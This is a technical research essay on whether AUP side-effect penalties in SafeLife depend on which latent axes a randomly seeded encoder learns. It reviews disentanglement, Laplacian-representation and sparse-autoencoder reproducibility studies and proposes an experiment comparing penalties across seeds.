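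*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) compares trained VAEs directly. Its method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, scores a model by how closely its axes match those of models trained with other seeds. The paper applies this method to 5,400 models, covering six objectives with six settings each, 50 seeds and three data sets.

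Two runs can be compared by feeding the same images to both encoders and recording the mean on every axis. A Lasso regression, which pushes unimportant weights to zero, then predicts each axis of the first run from all the axes of the second. The absolute values of the weights form a similarity matrix, with a row for each axis of one run and a column for each axis of the other. If the runs have learned the same axes in a different order, every row and column contains one large entry. Taking absolute values removes differences of sign, and standardizing each axis beforehand removes differences of scale. The method also leaves out unused axes, whose KL term is close to zero. For all but one of the objectives, models left about three of their ten axes unused on average.

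The score for a pair of runs takes the largest entry in each row and column, squares it, divides it by the sum of that row or column, and averages the results. Two runs with two identical axes score 1. If one run's axes are at 45 degrees to the other's, all four weights are about 0.71, and the score falls to

$$\frac{0.71^2}{0.71+0.71}\approx 0.35.$$

In their visual checks, Duan and colleagues treat scores above 0.4 as high and scores below 0.3 as low.

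The method assumes that disentangled runs resemble one another and that entangled runs differ from one another. The first assumption rests on work by Rolínek and colleagues on diagonal posteriors, which suggests that disentangling VAEs should keep arriving at the same axes up to order and sign. The assumption about entangled runs has less theory behind it and relies mainly on experiments with other kinds of network. Duan and colleagues checked both by eye, varying one latent axis at a time in randomly chosen models and looking at the decoded images. High-scoring models looked alike and low-scoring ones did not, which is almost guaranteed because the score measures similarity. The high-scoring models were also easier to interpret, which is more informative.

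The ranking had an average correlation of 0.54 with rankings from four label-based scores, or 0.60 when the comparisons included models with different settings. The label-based rankings had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. Runs that agree with other runs therefore tend to be disentangled, though there are many exceptions. Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022), in *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, found correlations of similar size by comparing how decoders' internal activity developed during training. With 25 seeds per setting, the correlations were between 0.60 and 0.69, but their method ranks settings, so it can't identify a good individual run.

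The standard VAE with $\beta=1$, the group most relevant to SafeLife, scored low. This means that with ten axes and the ordinary objective, training runs with different seeds tended to produce axes that did not match one to one.

Even high agreement between runs would not show that the encoders capture everything an impact penalty needs to track. Duan and colleagues warn that models which encode only some of the factors often score higher than models which encode all of them. Two encoders that both ignore the vase can agree perfectly, but a penalty based on either one would not penalize smashing it.

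They also tested whether the ranking predicts performance in reinforcement learning. They trained encoders at three values of $\beta$, with ten seeds each, for an agent that had to group shapes by colour. The ranking's correlation with the agent's learning speed was 0.56, and agents using the best-ranked encoders needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate than agents using the worst-ranked ones. Since both $\beta$ and the seed varied, we can't say how much of this difference the seed alone caused.

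### The Laplacian representation

The closest parallel to AUP in reinforcement learning is the Laplacian representation. It treats the states of an environment as nodes of a graph and links states that the agent moves between. It then gives each state a list of numbers, chosen so that linked states get similar ones. Ideally, these numbers are the state's entries in the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The first eigenvector has the same value at every state, the next few vary slowly across the environment, and later ones vary faster. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue measures how fast it varies.

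Researchers have used each dimension of this representation as the reward for a separate skill, or "option", which is a policy the agent can select as a unit and follow until it ends. As in SafeLife, a single learned coordinate serves as a reward function, so it matters whether training uniquely determines that coordinate.

For environments too large for exact computation, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, trained a neural network with outputs $f_1,\dots,f_d$ to minimize

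$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(f_i(s)-f_i(s')\big)^2\Big]$$

over observed moves from $s$ to $s'$. A second condition requires the outputs to be orthogonal and to have a fixed size, since otherwise they could all be zero. The sum is the squared distance between the codes of the two states. A rotation changes no distances, so every rotation of the best solution is equally good. This did no harm in their own application, where the agent earned reward for reducing its distance to a goal. It becomes a problem when a single coordinate is the reward.

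Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, removed the symmetry by giving the terms of the sum unequal weights. Two dimensions are enough to show why this works. Let the eigenvalues be $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, and rotate the two eigenvectors by an angle $\theta$. The terms become

$$\lambda_1\cos^2\theta+\lambda_2\sin^2\theta \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_1\sin^2\theta+\lambda_2\cos^2\theta.$$

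Their plain sum is $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$ at every angle. With a weight of 2 on the first term and 1 on the second, the sum is

$$2\lambda_1+\lambda_2+(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\sin^2\theta,$$

which is smallest when the axes are not rotated. Putting the larger weight on the first output makes it costly for that output to vary quickly. If the eigenvalues are equal, the last term vanishes and the rotation is free again, just as it is for a linear VAE when two directions have equal variance. The signs stay arbitrary in any case.

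Wang and colleagues tested both objectives with ten dimensions and three runs each, in mazes and sets of connected rooms. They measured the cosine similarity between each learned dimension and the true eigenvector, ignoring sign, where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity in each of the six experiments was between 0.22 and 0.31 for the original objective and between 0.78 and 0.99 for the weighted one. The original objective therefore found individual axes about as well as a uniformly random rotation of the ten axes would, which would average about 0.26.

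They also compared the three runs with each other. The original objective gave representations that "vary a lot across runs", while the weighted objective gave consistent ones. They present this comparison as a heat map, but the runs' similarities to the true axes set lower bounds on their similarities to each other. If two runs each have a similarity of 0.99 to the true axis on some dimension, their similarity to each other on that dimension is at least 0.96, ignoring sign. If each has only 0.78, the lower bound is 0.22.

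The difference also affected behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained two skills for each dimension, one rewarded for increasing the coordinate and one for decreasing it, so an arbitrary sign did not change the set of skills. Skills from the original objective all ended after a few steps. Skills from the weighted objective varied in length, and agents with them could reach distant rooms in about as many steps as nearby ones. Agents with the original skills typically needed more steps to reach distant rooms.

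Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023) explain the effect in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*. A skill ends where its coordinate reaches a local maximum or minimum. Rotation mixes slowly and quickly varying eigenvectors, which tends to create more of these points, so the agent reaches one sooner.

### Later work on the Laplacian objective

Unequal weights do not fully solve the problem. The proof that they identify the true axes assumes that the outputs are exactly orthogonal, but in practice training only penalizes departures from orthogonality. Gomez and colleagues show that, under such a penalty, gradient descent can still converge to rotated axes. The result then depends on the network's initial weights and on settings that nobody can tune properly without already knowing the true axes.

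An alternative, the augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective (ALLO), requires each output to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, but only the later output adjusts to make this true. The first output can therefore converge to the slowest-varying function, the second to the slowest-varying function orthogonal to the first, and so on. The true eigenvectors in the right order are provably the only stable result, apart from sign, provided that no two eigenvalues are equal.

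ALLO and the weighted objective were compared in 12 grid environments, with up to 60 seeds for each. When the network received the agent's coordinates as input, ALLO's average similarity to the true axes was above 0.99 in every environment except GridRoomSym-4, where it was 0.84. Symmetric layouts often have repeated eigenvalues, which would explain the lower figure. The weighted objective's average similarity ranged from 0.30 to more than 0.99. In one small maze it was 0.296 over 60 seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.016. All the runs in that maze missed the true axes by about the same amount, but they may have missed in different directions.

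The seed mattered much more when the input was images, which is closer to SafeLife. In one environment, the weighted objective averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.42. A spread that wide means that most runs either came close to the true axes or failed almost completely. ALLO also varied between seeds in the largest maze, where its average fell to 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.31. Gomez and colleagues report that in the weaker environments some seeds recovered the true axes, while for others the network's output collapsed to a constant. They suspect that unsuitable training settings were the cause. Making the axes identifiable therefore removed one cause of disagreement between seeds, but seeds can still disagree because training can fail to reach the solution.

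*Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ALLO as the most recent refinement of the objective, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses it to help an agent plan. *Revisiting Orbital Minimization Method for Neural Operator Decomposition* (2025) tests a rival objective on similar grids, with four runs, compared with ten for ALLO. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), an agent learns the representation while it plays, derives skills from it and then gathers new experience with those skills, so the axes shift as the agent's behaviour changes. Even when the solution is unique, Laplacian axes depend on the policy that collected the data, as SafeLife's axis does.

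### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders break down a language model's internal activity into thousands of latent axes, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Feature activations can't be negative, and standard training fixes the length of each feature's decoder vector, so differences between seeds can't come from arbitrary signs or scales.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the encoder vectors and between the decoder vectors. Autoencoders with about 32,000 features, trained on a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Those with 131,000 features, trained on a larger model, shared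 30%. Across nine seeds of the smaller autoencoder, about 35% of features appeared in only one run. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some of the disagreement comes from incomplete training. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the loss.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with 42%, because the language model, the number of features and the matching rule all differ. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Taken together, though, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, but with different axes within it, as happens with the original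 Laplacian objective. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

### From axes to penalties

None of these experiments measured an AUP penalty, and all of them used encoders with at least two axes. SafeLife's default encoder has only one, which can't rotate, so the low agreement among ten-axis VAEs may overstate how much its axis varies between runs. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues also give some reason for optimism. In their autoencoders, the features that mattered most for reconstruction were the most reproducible, and a single-axis VAE has to use its axis for whatever helps reconstruction most. But this is an analogy between very different networks, and the axis might still vary between runs if two features of the screen are about equally useful for reconstruction.

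The same experiments likely understate how much axes differ between training runs, because their comparisons of VAE and Laplacian axes all ignore sign. Two encoders that differ only in the sign of their axes count as identical, even though their penalties can differ greatly.

Similar axes can also produce very different penalties, because similarity is averaged over all the screens in a data set. In the room with the vase and the lamp, suppose that the vase is intact in 99% of the training screens and the lamp is on in half of them, independently of the vase. One run's axis follows $l+v$ and another's follows $l$ alone. Their correlation is 0.98, which would count as a match in any of these studies, yet the penalty for smashing the vase is 20 under the first and zero under the second. Benchmarks such as dSprites don't reveal this problem because they contain every combination of factors equally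 often. Screens from random play may not be balanced in this way, and some kinds of damage may be rare in them.

Dissimilar axes can also give the same penalty. If the vase is broken in half the screens, $v$ and $v+3l$ have a correlation of only 0.32, but the penalty for smashing the vase is 20 under both because the lamp's contribution cancels.

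## Whether it matters that the auxiliary goal is arbitrary

The objection to taking an auxiliary goal from an autoencoder has four steps:

1. The training data do not determine the latent axes.
2. The AUP penalty depends on the latent axes.
3. What the penalty protects therefore depends partly on chance.
4. A safety penalty should not depend on chance.

The claim about the data holds only within limits. For SafeLife's single latent axis, chance always determines the sign, but it determines which feature the axis follows only if several features nearly tie or training stops short of the best solution. An encoder with several axes leaves more to chance.

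The claim about the penalty also has limits because some changes to the axes are harmless or can be offset by adjusting $\lambda$. But other changes can shrink the penalty for some kind of damage tenfold or remove it, as in the example of the vase and the lamp. In those cases, what the penalty protects depends partly on chance.

The last step is a value judgement, and it is too strong. It would rule out nearly every neural network, since training starts from random weights. Few people mind this in a network that recognizes handwritten digits, because they can check on a test set whether it works. An impact penalty is harder to test because its purpose is to prevent damage that nobody thought to list. SafeLife has a hidden score for green cells, but no score covers everything that could go wrong in a real factory. A more defensible version is that chance should not determine how much damage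 a penalty prevents, unless the designers can measure the effect or average it out.

### Random goals by design

The main reply is that AUP used arbitrary goals from the start. The blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes the gridworld goals as "totally random" and uninformative about what the designers wanted. Arbitrariness is not a defect if damage lowers attainable value under most goals, because almost any goal can then be used to detect the damage. The agent can still make large changes that its task requires, because the task reward offsets the penalty, but it gets no such reward for unnecessary changes.

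In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give everyday examples of how pursuing one goal affects the ability to pursue an unrelated one, such as a hiker who can't get to the airport as quickly. The paper's evidence comes from small gridworlds, including one where the agent can irreversibly wedge a crate into a corner. They argue that if optimal values under different goals were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", but five were enough in their experiments.

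The SafeLife results seem to strengthen the case. AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks with a single auxiliary goal. If it worked by sampling enough goals to cover the states an agent could lose access to, a world with billions of states would need a huge number of goals. The results suggest instead that damage affects many goals at once.

There is also some theory behind the reply. Suppose designers draw auxiliary rewards from a known distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Turner points out that the AUP penalty is then a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average over random samples, of the expected penalty

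$$\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big|Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q^*_R(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\big]\Big|.$$

The inequality holds because gains and losses can cancel in the average change on the right, but not in the expected penalty on the left. For example, if an action raises the value of half the goals by 10 and lowers the value of the other half by 10, the agent's average ability to pursue goals stays the same, but the expected penalty is 10. The inequality implies that any action that greatly changes this average ability must have a large expected penalty.

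Turner also proves that if $\mathcal{D}$ is a continuous distribution over all bounded reward functions, the expected penalty is zero only when the action and the no-op lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Every side effect therefore gets some penalty, although it may be tiny. This guarantee doesn't hold for goals taken from an encoder. If two situations have the same code and the agent can reach the same codes from both, every weighted sum of the code gives them the same value, so drawing more weights can't distinguish them.

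Later work also relies on diversity among the goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an AUP-style penalty in a ranked list of objectives for an agent that should accept correction. Its proofs require a sufficiently diverse set of auxiliary goals but no particular goal, and a single latent axis doesn't provide that diversity. The designers may also choose to include a goal such as keeping the off-switch within reach.

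### The correlation hypothesis

Turner and colleagues suspect that a single goal works in SafeLife because optimal values are "heavily correlated across reward functions", but they do not measure the correlation. If so, destroying a pattern would lower optimal value under a wide range of goals, usually including whichever one the designers happened to draw. Turner's dissertation likewise conjectures that AUP protects green cells because destroying them reduces the agent's average ability to pursue goals.

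A NeurIPS referee of the paper by Turner and colleagues found an explanation along these lines unconvincing, objecting that it confused variation across auxiliary rewards with variation across harmful actions. The difference is important because two goals' optimal values can be highly correlated across states even when one goal ignores a particular kind of damage. Suppose that being free to move rather than walled in adds 10 to the optimal value under both goals, and that an intact green pattern adds another 3 under the first goal only. If each condition holds in half of all states, independently of the other, the two sets of values have a correlation of 0.96. Yet destroying the pattern lowers the value by 3 under the first goal and doesn't change it under the second.

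The reply succeeds only if the damaging action itself lowers value under most goals, which depends on how we draw the goals. Suppose, in an idealized world, that the agent can go at once to any of $N$ states and stay there, and that each state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, as in the gridworlds. The agent's best plan is to stay in the state with the highest reward. Damage that makes half of the states unreachable removes the best state under exactly half of the goals, and the penalty is zero under the other half. With one random goal, the penalty would therefore be zero half the time, but with five it would be zero under all of them only about 3% of the time.

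The penalty also shrinks as the number of states grows. The highest of $N$ such rewards averages $N/(N+1)$, so losing half the states lowers the best reward per step by only about $1/N$ on average. With 40 states and the gridworlds' discount factor of 0.996, this adds up to a penalty of about 6. With a million states, the penalty is about 0.00025, because the agent can almost always find another state that is nearly as good. The effect is less extreme in real environments, where travel takes time and discounting gives nearby states more weight. Even so, independent rewards for every state may be unsuitable for SafeLife because they are hard to learn and would barely penalize the loss of a pattern.

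Goals based on a few features avoid this problem. If a goal rewards intact patterns, destroying one is penalized however many states remain. But then the choice of features determines which damage is penalized, and a goal may leave out a feature or reward its absence. The correlation hypothesis is most plausible for damage that limits the agent in general, such as getting trapped or being switched off, and less plausible for damage to a single object that few goals involve.

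### Chance that designers can average out

Random draws from a known distribution differ from the accidents of training an encoder because designers can calculate how many goals they need for a given reliability. Suppose each goal penalizes some damage by either 20 or 0, with equal probability. The penalty from one goal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The average penalty over 30 independent goals has the same mean, but its standard deviation is only 1.8.

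Now suppose instead that all the goals come from a single encoder. Half of all training runs produce an encoder that records the damage, so that every goal penalizes it by 20. The other half produce an encoder that ignores it, so that every goal gives a penalty of 0. The average over training runs is again 10, but the standard deviation is 10 however many goals we draw. In general, if $e$ is the trained encoder, $P_1$ is the penalty from one randomly weighted goal and $P$ is the average over $n$ goals with independent weights, then

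$$\operatorname{Var}(P)=\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(P_1\mid e)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[P_1\mid e]\big).$$

Adding auxiliary goals reduces only the first term, which comes from the random weights. The second term comes from differences between encoders, and nobody chose or measured the distribution of encoders. The default SafeLife setting has one axis and no random weights, so all its variation comes from differences between encoders.

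In small worlds, researchers can check whether arbitrary goals protect what matters. In their work on side effect regularization, Turner and colleagues propose training an AUP agent with random auxiliary goals in two gridworlds, revealing a "true" goal at step 10, and scoring how well the agent can do on it from then on. They average the score over several distributions of true goals, which the agent never sees in training, to measure how broad the protection is. The test requires exact optimal values, which are infeasible to compute in SafeLife.

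### The encoder against a random projection

SafeLife allows a more limited comparison between two arbitrary goals, the encoder's output and the randomly weighted sum of pixels, called the random projection. If nearly every goal registered damage equally well, the two should protect green cells about equally. The table gives side effects as a percentage of those caused by an agent trained without a penalty. For three of the tasks, Turner and colleagues describe the projection's results only in words.

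| Task | Encoder | Random projection |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | Slight reduction |
| Remove red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | About 100% |
| Build patterns, more green cells (append-still) | 63% | Slightly worse than the encoder |
| Build patterns near random spawners (append-spawn) | 39% | 52% |

The encoder did better on all four tasks, most clearly on append-still-easy. There the projection caused about as many side effects as DQN, a different learning algorithm, trained without a penalty, and earned less task reward than the encoder. But on append-spawn, the projection earned as much task reward as the encoder and cut side effects by 48%. One sentence in the paper describes the projection's performance on this task as extremely poor, but the discussion section is consistent with the figure. Turner and colleagues conclude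 that AUP works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative rewards.

The same referee concluded instead that the choice of auxiliary set "seems to matter", and contrasted AUP with reachability-based penalties, which penalize an agent for losing access to states and need no auxiliary goals. Both readings are compatible with the table, because arbitrary goals can protect green cells but some protect them much better than others.

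The comparison doesn't show why the projection and the encoder gave different results. In Turner and colleagues' table of settings, $\lambda$ stayed at 0.001 for the projection but rose to 0.1 for the encoder. The smaller $\lambda$ doesn't necessarily make the projection's penalty weaker, because the two rewards have different scales. A sum over 1,000 pixels with weights averaging one half could vary by hundreds, while a latent coordinate typically varies by a few units. The projection may also be harder to learn. These differences could explain its results even if both goals were equally good in principle.

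A third method avoided arbitrary goals by penalizing every difference between the current screen and the initial one. It caused fewer side effects than the encoder on prune-still-easy and append-still, but earned less task reward. On append-spawn, where the world keeps changing by itself, it usually earned none. The arbitrary goal was the better choice on that task, so removing arbitrariness is not always worth the lost reward.

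### More goals and more latent axes

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of goals and the final value of $\lambda$ on append-still-easy. Each result in the table averages 15 training runs with eight levels per run and a single latent axis. A lower side-effect score is better.

| Setting | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| One goal, final $\lambda=0.1$ (default) | 2.19 | 30.9 |
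| Two goals | 2.42 | 29.6 |
| Four goals | 3.77 | 9.6 |
| Eight goals | 1.27 | 0.2 |
| One goal, final $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| One goal, final $\lambda=1$ | 0.34 | 3.2 |

With the default setting, the penalized agent caused 52% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent here, but only 27.8% as many in the main comparison on the same task. Small differences between settings therefore deserve little weight.

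The results for four and eight goals are too large to dismiss in this way. Four goals gave more side effects and far less task reward than one. Eight goals gave fewer side effects, but the agent earned almost no reward, and an agent that does little tends to have few side effects. The goals were not diverse, since they all rewarded the same axis and differed at most in scale. The results therefore don't clearly contradict the reply that averaging over more arbitrary goals should make the penalty more reliable.

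A difference in scale alone can't account for the results. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 with one goal gave both fewer side effects and more task reward than using four goals or eight. Errors in the learned action values might explain this. Each goal had its own network, and an error in either direction can create a penalty for a harmless action, while the no-op always has a penalty of zero. If these errors follow a standard normal distribution, one network gives a harmless action a penalty below 0.2 about 16% of the time. The average over eight networks almost never falls that low. With one network, the agent might find useful actions that happen to have low penalties, but with eight, nearly every action except the no-op would have a high one. Nobody has tested this explanation. Turner and colleagues write that better interpretability of the learned values would help explain the results.

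The other experiment used one auxiliary goal and varied the number of latent axes and training levels. Each cell gives the side-effect score, with the task reward in brackets.

| Training levels | No penalty | 1 axis | 4 axes | 16 axes | 64 axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 (31.4) | 2.19 (30.9) | 2.52 (32.1) | 2.91 (35.4) | 2.49 (25.6) |
| 16 | 4.45 (31.6) | 2.89 (25.3) | 3.41 (30.7) | 4.25 (28.1) | 3.95 (27.9) |
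| 32 | 4.12 (33.5) | 3.01 (25.5) | 3.39 (27.7) | 3.93 (29.3) | 4.05 (26.9) |
| Unlimited | 5.04 (32.1) | 3.93 (26.1) | 4.22 (30.7) | 3.95 (32.0) | 4.16 (29.5) |

One axis gave the lowest side-effect score in every row. It also gave the lowest task reward in every row except the first, so some of its advantage may come from the agent doing less. With unlimited levels, the side-effect score with 16 axes was only negligibly higher, and the agent earned as much task reward as one without a penalty. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes an early version of the SafeLife experiments that also used 16 axes and a single random weighting, and in which the agent completed most levels.

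Turner and colleagues attribute the general pattern to the difficulty of learning. Their training curves show that agents make slower progress on auxiliary rewards from encoders with more axes, which presumably makes the learned action values less accurate. Another referee pointed out that the effect of extra axes therefore can't be separated from the effect of poor approximation. Extra axes also change the scale of the reward. If 16 uncorrelated axes each have variance near 1, a weighted sum with random weights between 0 and 1 typically has a standard deviation of about 2.3, which is comparable to more than doubling $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ reduced side effects in the other experiment, so the change in scale alone should have reduced them here too, which is the opposite of what happened. The cause could be inaccurate learning, the features on the additional axes, or the way their signs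 combined.

### The task reward as auxiliary goal

The clearest evidence that some goals protect very little comes from an experiment that a referee suggested. Turner and colleagues used the task reward itself as the auxiliary goal, and the agent earned about as much reward and caused about as many side effects as one trained without a penalty. They found that changes in attainable task reward did not correlate with side effects. This makes sense, because an agent can destroy green patterns without losing any ability to build grey patterns or remove red ones.

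This result limits the correlation hypothesis, because damage to green cells did not noticeably lower attainable value under a learnable goal in the same world. However, SafeLife's designers deliberately made the task reward independent of green cells, so it isn't a typical arbitrary goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of arbitrary goals would fail in the same way.

It also does not show that deliberately chosen goals are better. The task reward was the least arbitrary auxiliary goal that Turner and colleagues tried in SafeLife, and it protected less than the output of an unlabelled latent axis. In the gridworld paper, they had suggested choosing goals from earlier training in handling vases, cleaning and making widgets. Such goals depend directly on things the designers want to preserve, and what a goal depends on matters more than whether someone chose it.

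### Which premises stand

It remains true, in a limited sense, that the data leave the latent axes partly undetermined and that the penalty depends on those axes. Chance can therefore affect what the penalty protects. This doesn't justify a blanket rule against chance, because designers can average over random goals from a known distribution, but they can't do so with a single encoder. The encoder's arbitrariness would still be harmless if nearly every goal protected the same things. However, the task reward is a goal that protects little, and the random projection suggests that others do too.

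It is still unknown how much the latent axes contribute to such differences, because none of these experiments changed the axes while keeping everything else the same. The projection differed from the encoder in its $\lambda$ schedule and possibly in how easy it was to learn, and the task reward used no encoder. Adding goals left the single axis unchanged, and adding axes also made the reward harder to learn.

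## Whether different random seeds give different penalties

A direct way to find out how much the latent axes matter is to train the encoder several times and compare the penalties for the same actions. Let $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_m,a_m)$ be a fixed list of states and actions. Let $e$ be a trained encoder and $q$ an auxiliary Q-function, meaning a network trained to estimate action values when the encoder's output is the reward. The penalty profile of this pair is the list of the penalties

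$$p_k(e,q)=\big|Q_{e,q}(s_k,a_k)-Q_{e,q}(s_k,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad k=1,\dots,m.$$

The profile leaves out $\lambda$, the task reward and the final agent, so it contains only what the encoder and the Q-function contribute.

### Latent axes, penalties and behaviour

A new seed may change the latent axis, the penalty for the same action, or the agent's behavior. A different axis doesn't guarantee a different penalty, nor does a different penalty guarantee different behavior. In the room with the vase and the lamp, the axes $v$ and $v+3l$ are only weakly correlated, yet they give the same penalty for smashing the vase. Penalties can also differ when the encoder is the same, because two Q-functions trained for it each have their own errors.

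Different penalties may also produce the same behaviour. Suppose a shortcut that smashes the vase earns the agent 1 more unit of task reward than a detour, $\lambda=0.1$, and no other action has a penalty. The agent does best to take the detour whenever the penalty for smashing the vase is above 10. That penalty was 20 when the axis followed the vase, 14.1 when the axis was turned by 45 degrees, and 2 when its sign was reversed. Turning the axis cuts the penalty by about 30% without changing the agent's choice, while reversing the sign makes the agent smash the vase.

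Behaviour can change even when the penalty stays the same. After a referee asked whether an agent might cause more side effects if trained for more than five million steps, Turner and colleagues continued training with three seeds to 15 million steps. The side-effect score fell by 24% on append-still-easy, 53% on append-still and 12% on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17% on append-spawn. The encoder and the auxiliary Q-function are frozen at this stage, so unless $\lambda$ also changed, the agents caused quite different amounts of damage under the same penalty profile. Different side-effect scores in two runs are therefore weak evidence that their penalties differ.

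### What the SafeLife runs show

In the final paper, Turner and colleagues trained AUP 18 times on each task. They generated four sets of eight levels, using five seeds on each of three sets and three seeds on the fourth. The appendix shows a learning curve for every run and an average curve for each level set. From these curves, they conclude that AUP's performance seems sensitive to the choice of levels. They don't comment on how much performance varies between seeds within a level set.

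The curves give only a rough answer, because they are smoothed and no table lists each run's final score. On append-still-easy, the scale for the side-effect score reaches 17.5 in the plot of single runs and 14 in the plot of level-set averages. The two limits are 14 and 10 on prune-still-easy, 20 and 17.5 on append-still, and 17.5 and 14 on append-spawn. Some single runs must therefore have gone well above the average for their level set at some point. But the peaks may come from early in training, when the penalty had barely begun to act, so we can't tell from the scales how far apart the runs ended.

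The results also differ between versions of the paper. The version that the referees read reports only three runs per task, each on a new set of levels. In that version, penalized agents caused less than 5% of the side effects that unpenalized agents caused on append-still-easy. In the final version, the figure was 27.8% in the main comparison and 52% in the experiment on settings. Seeds and levels could account for much of this range, but the code or the settings may also have changed between versions. The authors had also tuned their settings on append-still-easy. Choosing among many settings based on three runs each tends to favour one whose runs were lucky, and its score is then likely to get worse in new runs.

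Some of the apparent variation comes from how the runs were scored. A referee noticed that the default setting had a side-effect score of about zero in the experiment on settings, but clearly more than zero in the learning curves. The authors explained that the first figure came from the last episode of each run and the second from a rolling average over episodes. An agent can easily get through one episode without touching a green pattern, so the last episodes of three runs are a poor guide to how the agents usually behave.

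Turner and colleagues also note that auxiliary reward is not comparable across trials, and that readers should judge learning by the slope of the reward curves. The slope doesn't depend on the encoder's zero point, but it does depend on the encoder's scale. Penalties depend on that scale too, so a penalty of 5 in one run and 10 in another may differ only because the encoders' scales differ.

A referee also wondered whether the AUP penalty could help to decide when to stop training, since designers can't observe the true side effects in a real application. A falling penalty might be informative within one run, but when two runs are compared, the agent with the lower penalty could just have an encoder whose output barely changes when the agent does damage.

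### Why these runs do not answer the question

A new seed in SafeLife changes the encoder, its training screens, and the initial weights of the auxiliary Q-function and the final agent. If two runs on the same levels end with different side-effect scores, any of these changes could be the cause. The paper reports rewards, episode lengths and side-effect scores, but no penalties for individual actions.

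The sensitivity to levels is just as hard to interpret. Some sets may have green patterns that are harder to avoid. But the encoder trains on screens from the same eight levels, so it may also learn a different feature from each set, which would change the penalty. Turner and colleagues trained every method on the same sets, so the unpenalized agents could help to separate these explanations. If their scores rose and fell with those of the AUP agents, level difficulty would be the likely cause. But the appendix gives curves by level set only for AUP. Even if AUP varied more than the unpenalized agents, the cause could be the auxiliary Q-function rather than the encoder, because both learn from those levels.

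The earlier gridworld experiments have a milder form of the same problem. Turner averaged the results over 50 trials, drawing new auxiliary goals for each trial and learning their action values from new exploration. *Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that using fewer goals hurt performance most in Options, the level with the crate. An early version of the SafeLife paper states that good performance there required 25 goals, although the gridworld paper reports that five were enough. With few goals, an agent's behaviour could therefore depend on which ones were drawn. But since each trial also repeated the learning, some of the failures may have come from badly estimated values.

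### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the SafeLife runs or a comparison of AUP penalties across seeds. Code for an early version of the experiments is public. The closest thing to an independent reimplementation is udeepam's *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a code repository that adapts AUP to Procgen, a collection of procedurally generated video games. It has one command for training an auxiliary Q-function and saving it to a file, and another for training an agent with the penalty. This makes it convenient for comparing Q-functions, but the repository gives no results.

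Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, used a different method on SafeLife. They trained one agent only to avoid side effects, then trained a second agent on a task and penalized it when its action probabilities differed from the first agent's. They describe their method as complementary to AUP but did not run AUP.

Their evaluation does address one source of noise, the large variation in scores that procedurally generated levels cause. They tested each agent on the same 100 held-out levels every 100,000 steps and kept the best version so far. The fixed levels make agents easier to compare, but keeping only the best version hides some of the variation that a study of seeds would need to measure.

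### How to compare penalties across seeds

An experiment could isolate the encoder's effect by training several encoders on the same screens, training several Q-functions for each encoder, and computing a penalty profile for every Q-function.

The states should come from outside the runs being compared, since each run would otherwise supply the situations its own agent tends to reach. They should also include situations where the agent can do damage. One option is to take 500 states from random play and 500 from an agent trained without a penalty, which often walks through green patterns. SafeLife has eight actions besides the no-op, so 1,000 states give 8,000 state-action pairs.

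The researchers can use the simulator to find out which of these actions are harmful. For each pair, they would take the action, let the level run without further action, and compute the side-effect score. They would not use these scores in training, only to see whether encoders disagree about real damage or about trivial moves.

The main experiment might use ten encoders trained on the same stored set of 100,000 screens. The encoders would differ only in their initial weights, the order of the screens and the codes sampled in training. Five Q-functions for each encoder would give 50 profiles. Training more encoders on screens from new random play or from other levels could show how much the data add to the variation.

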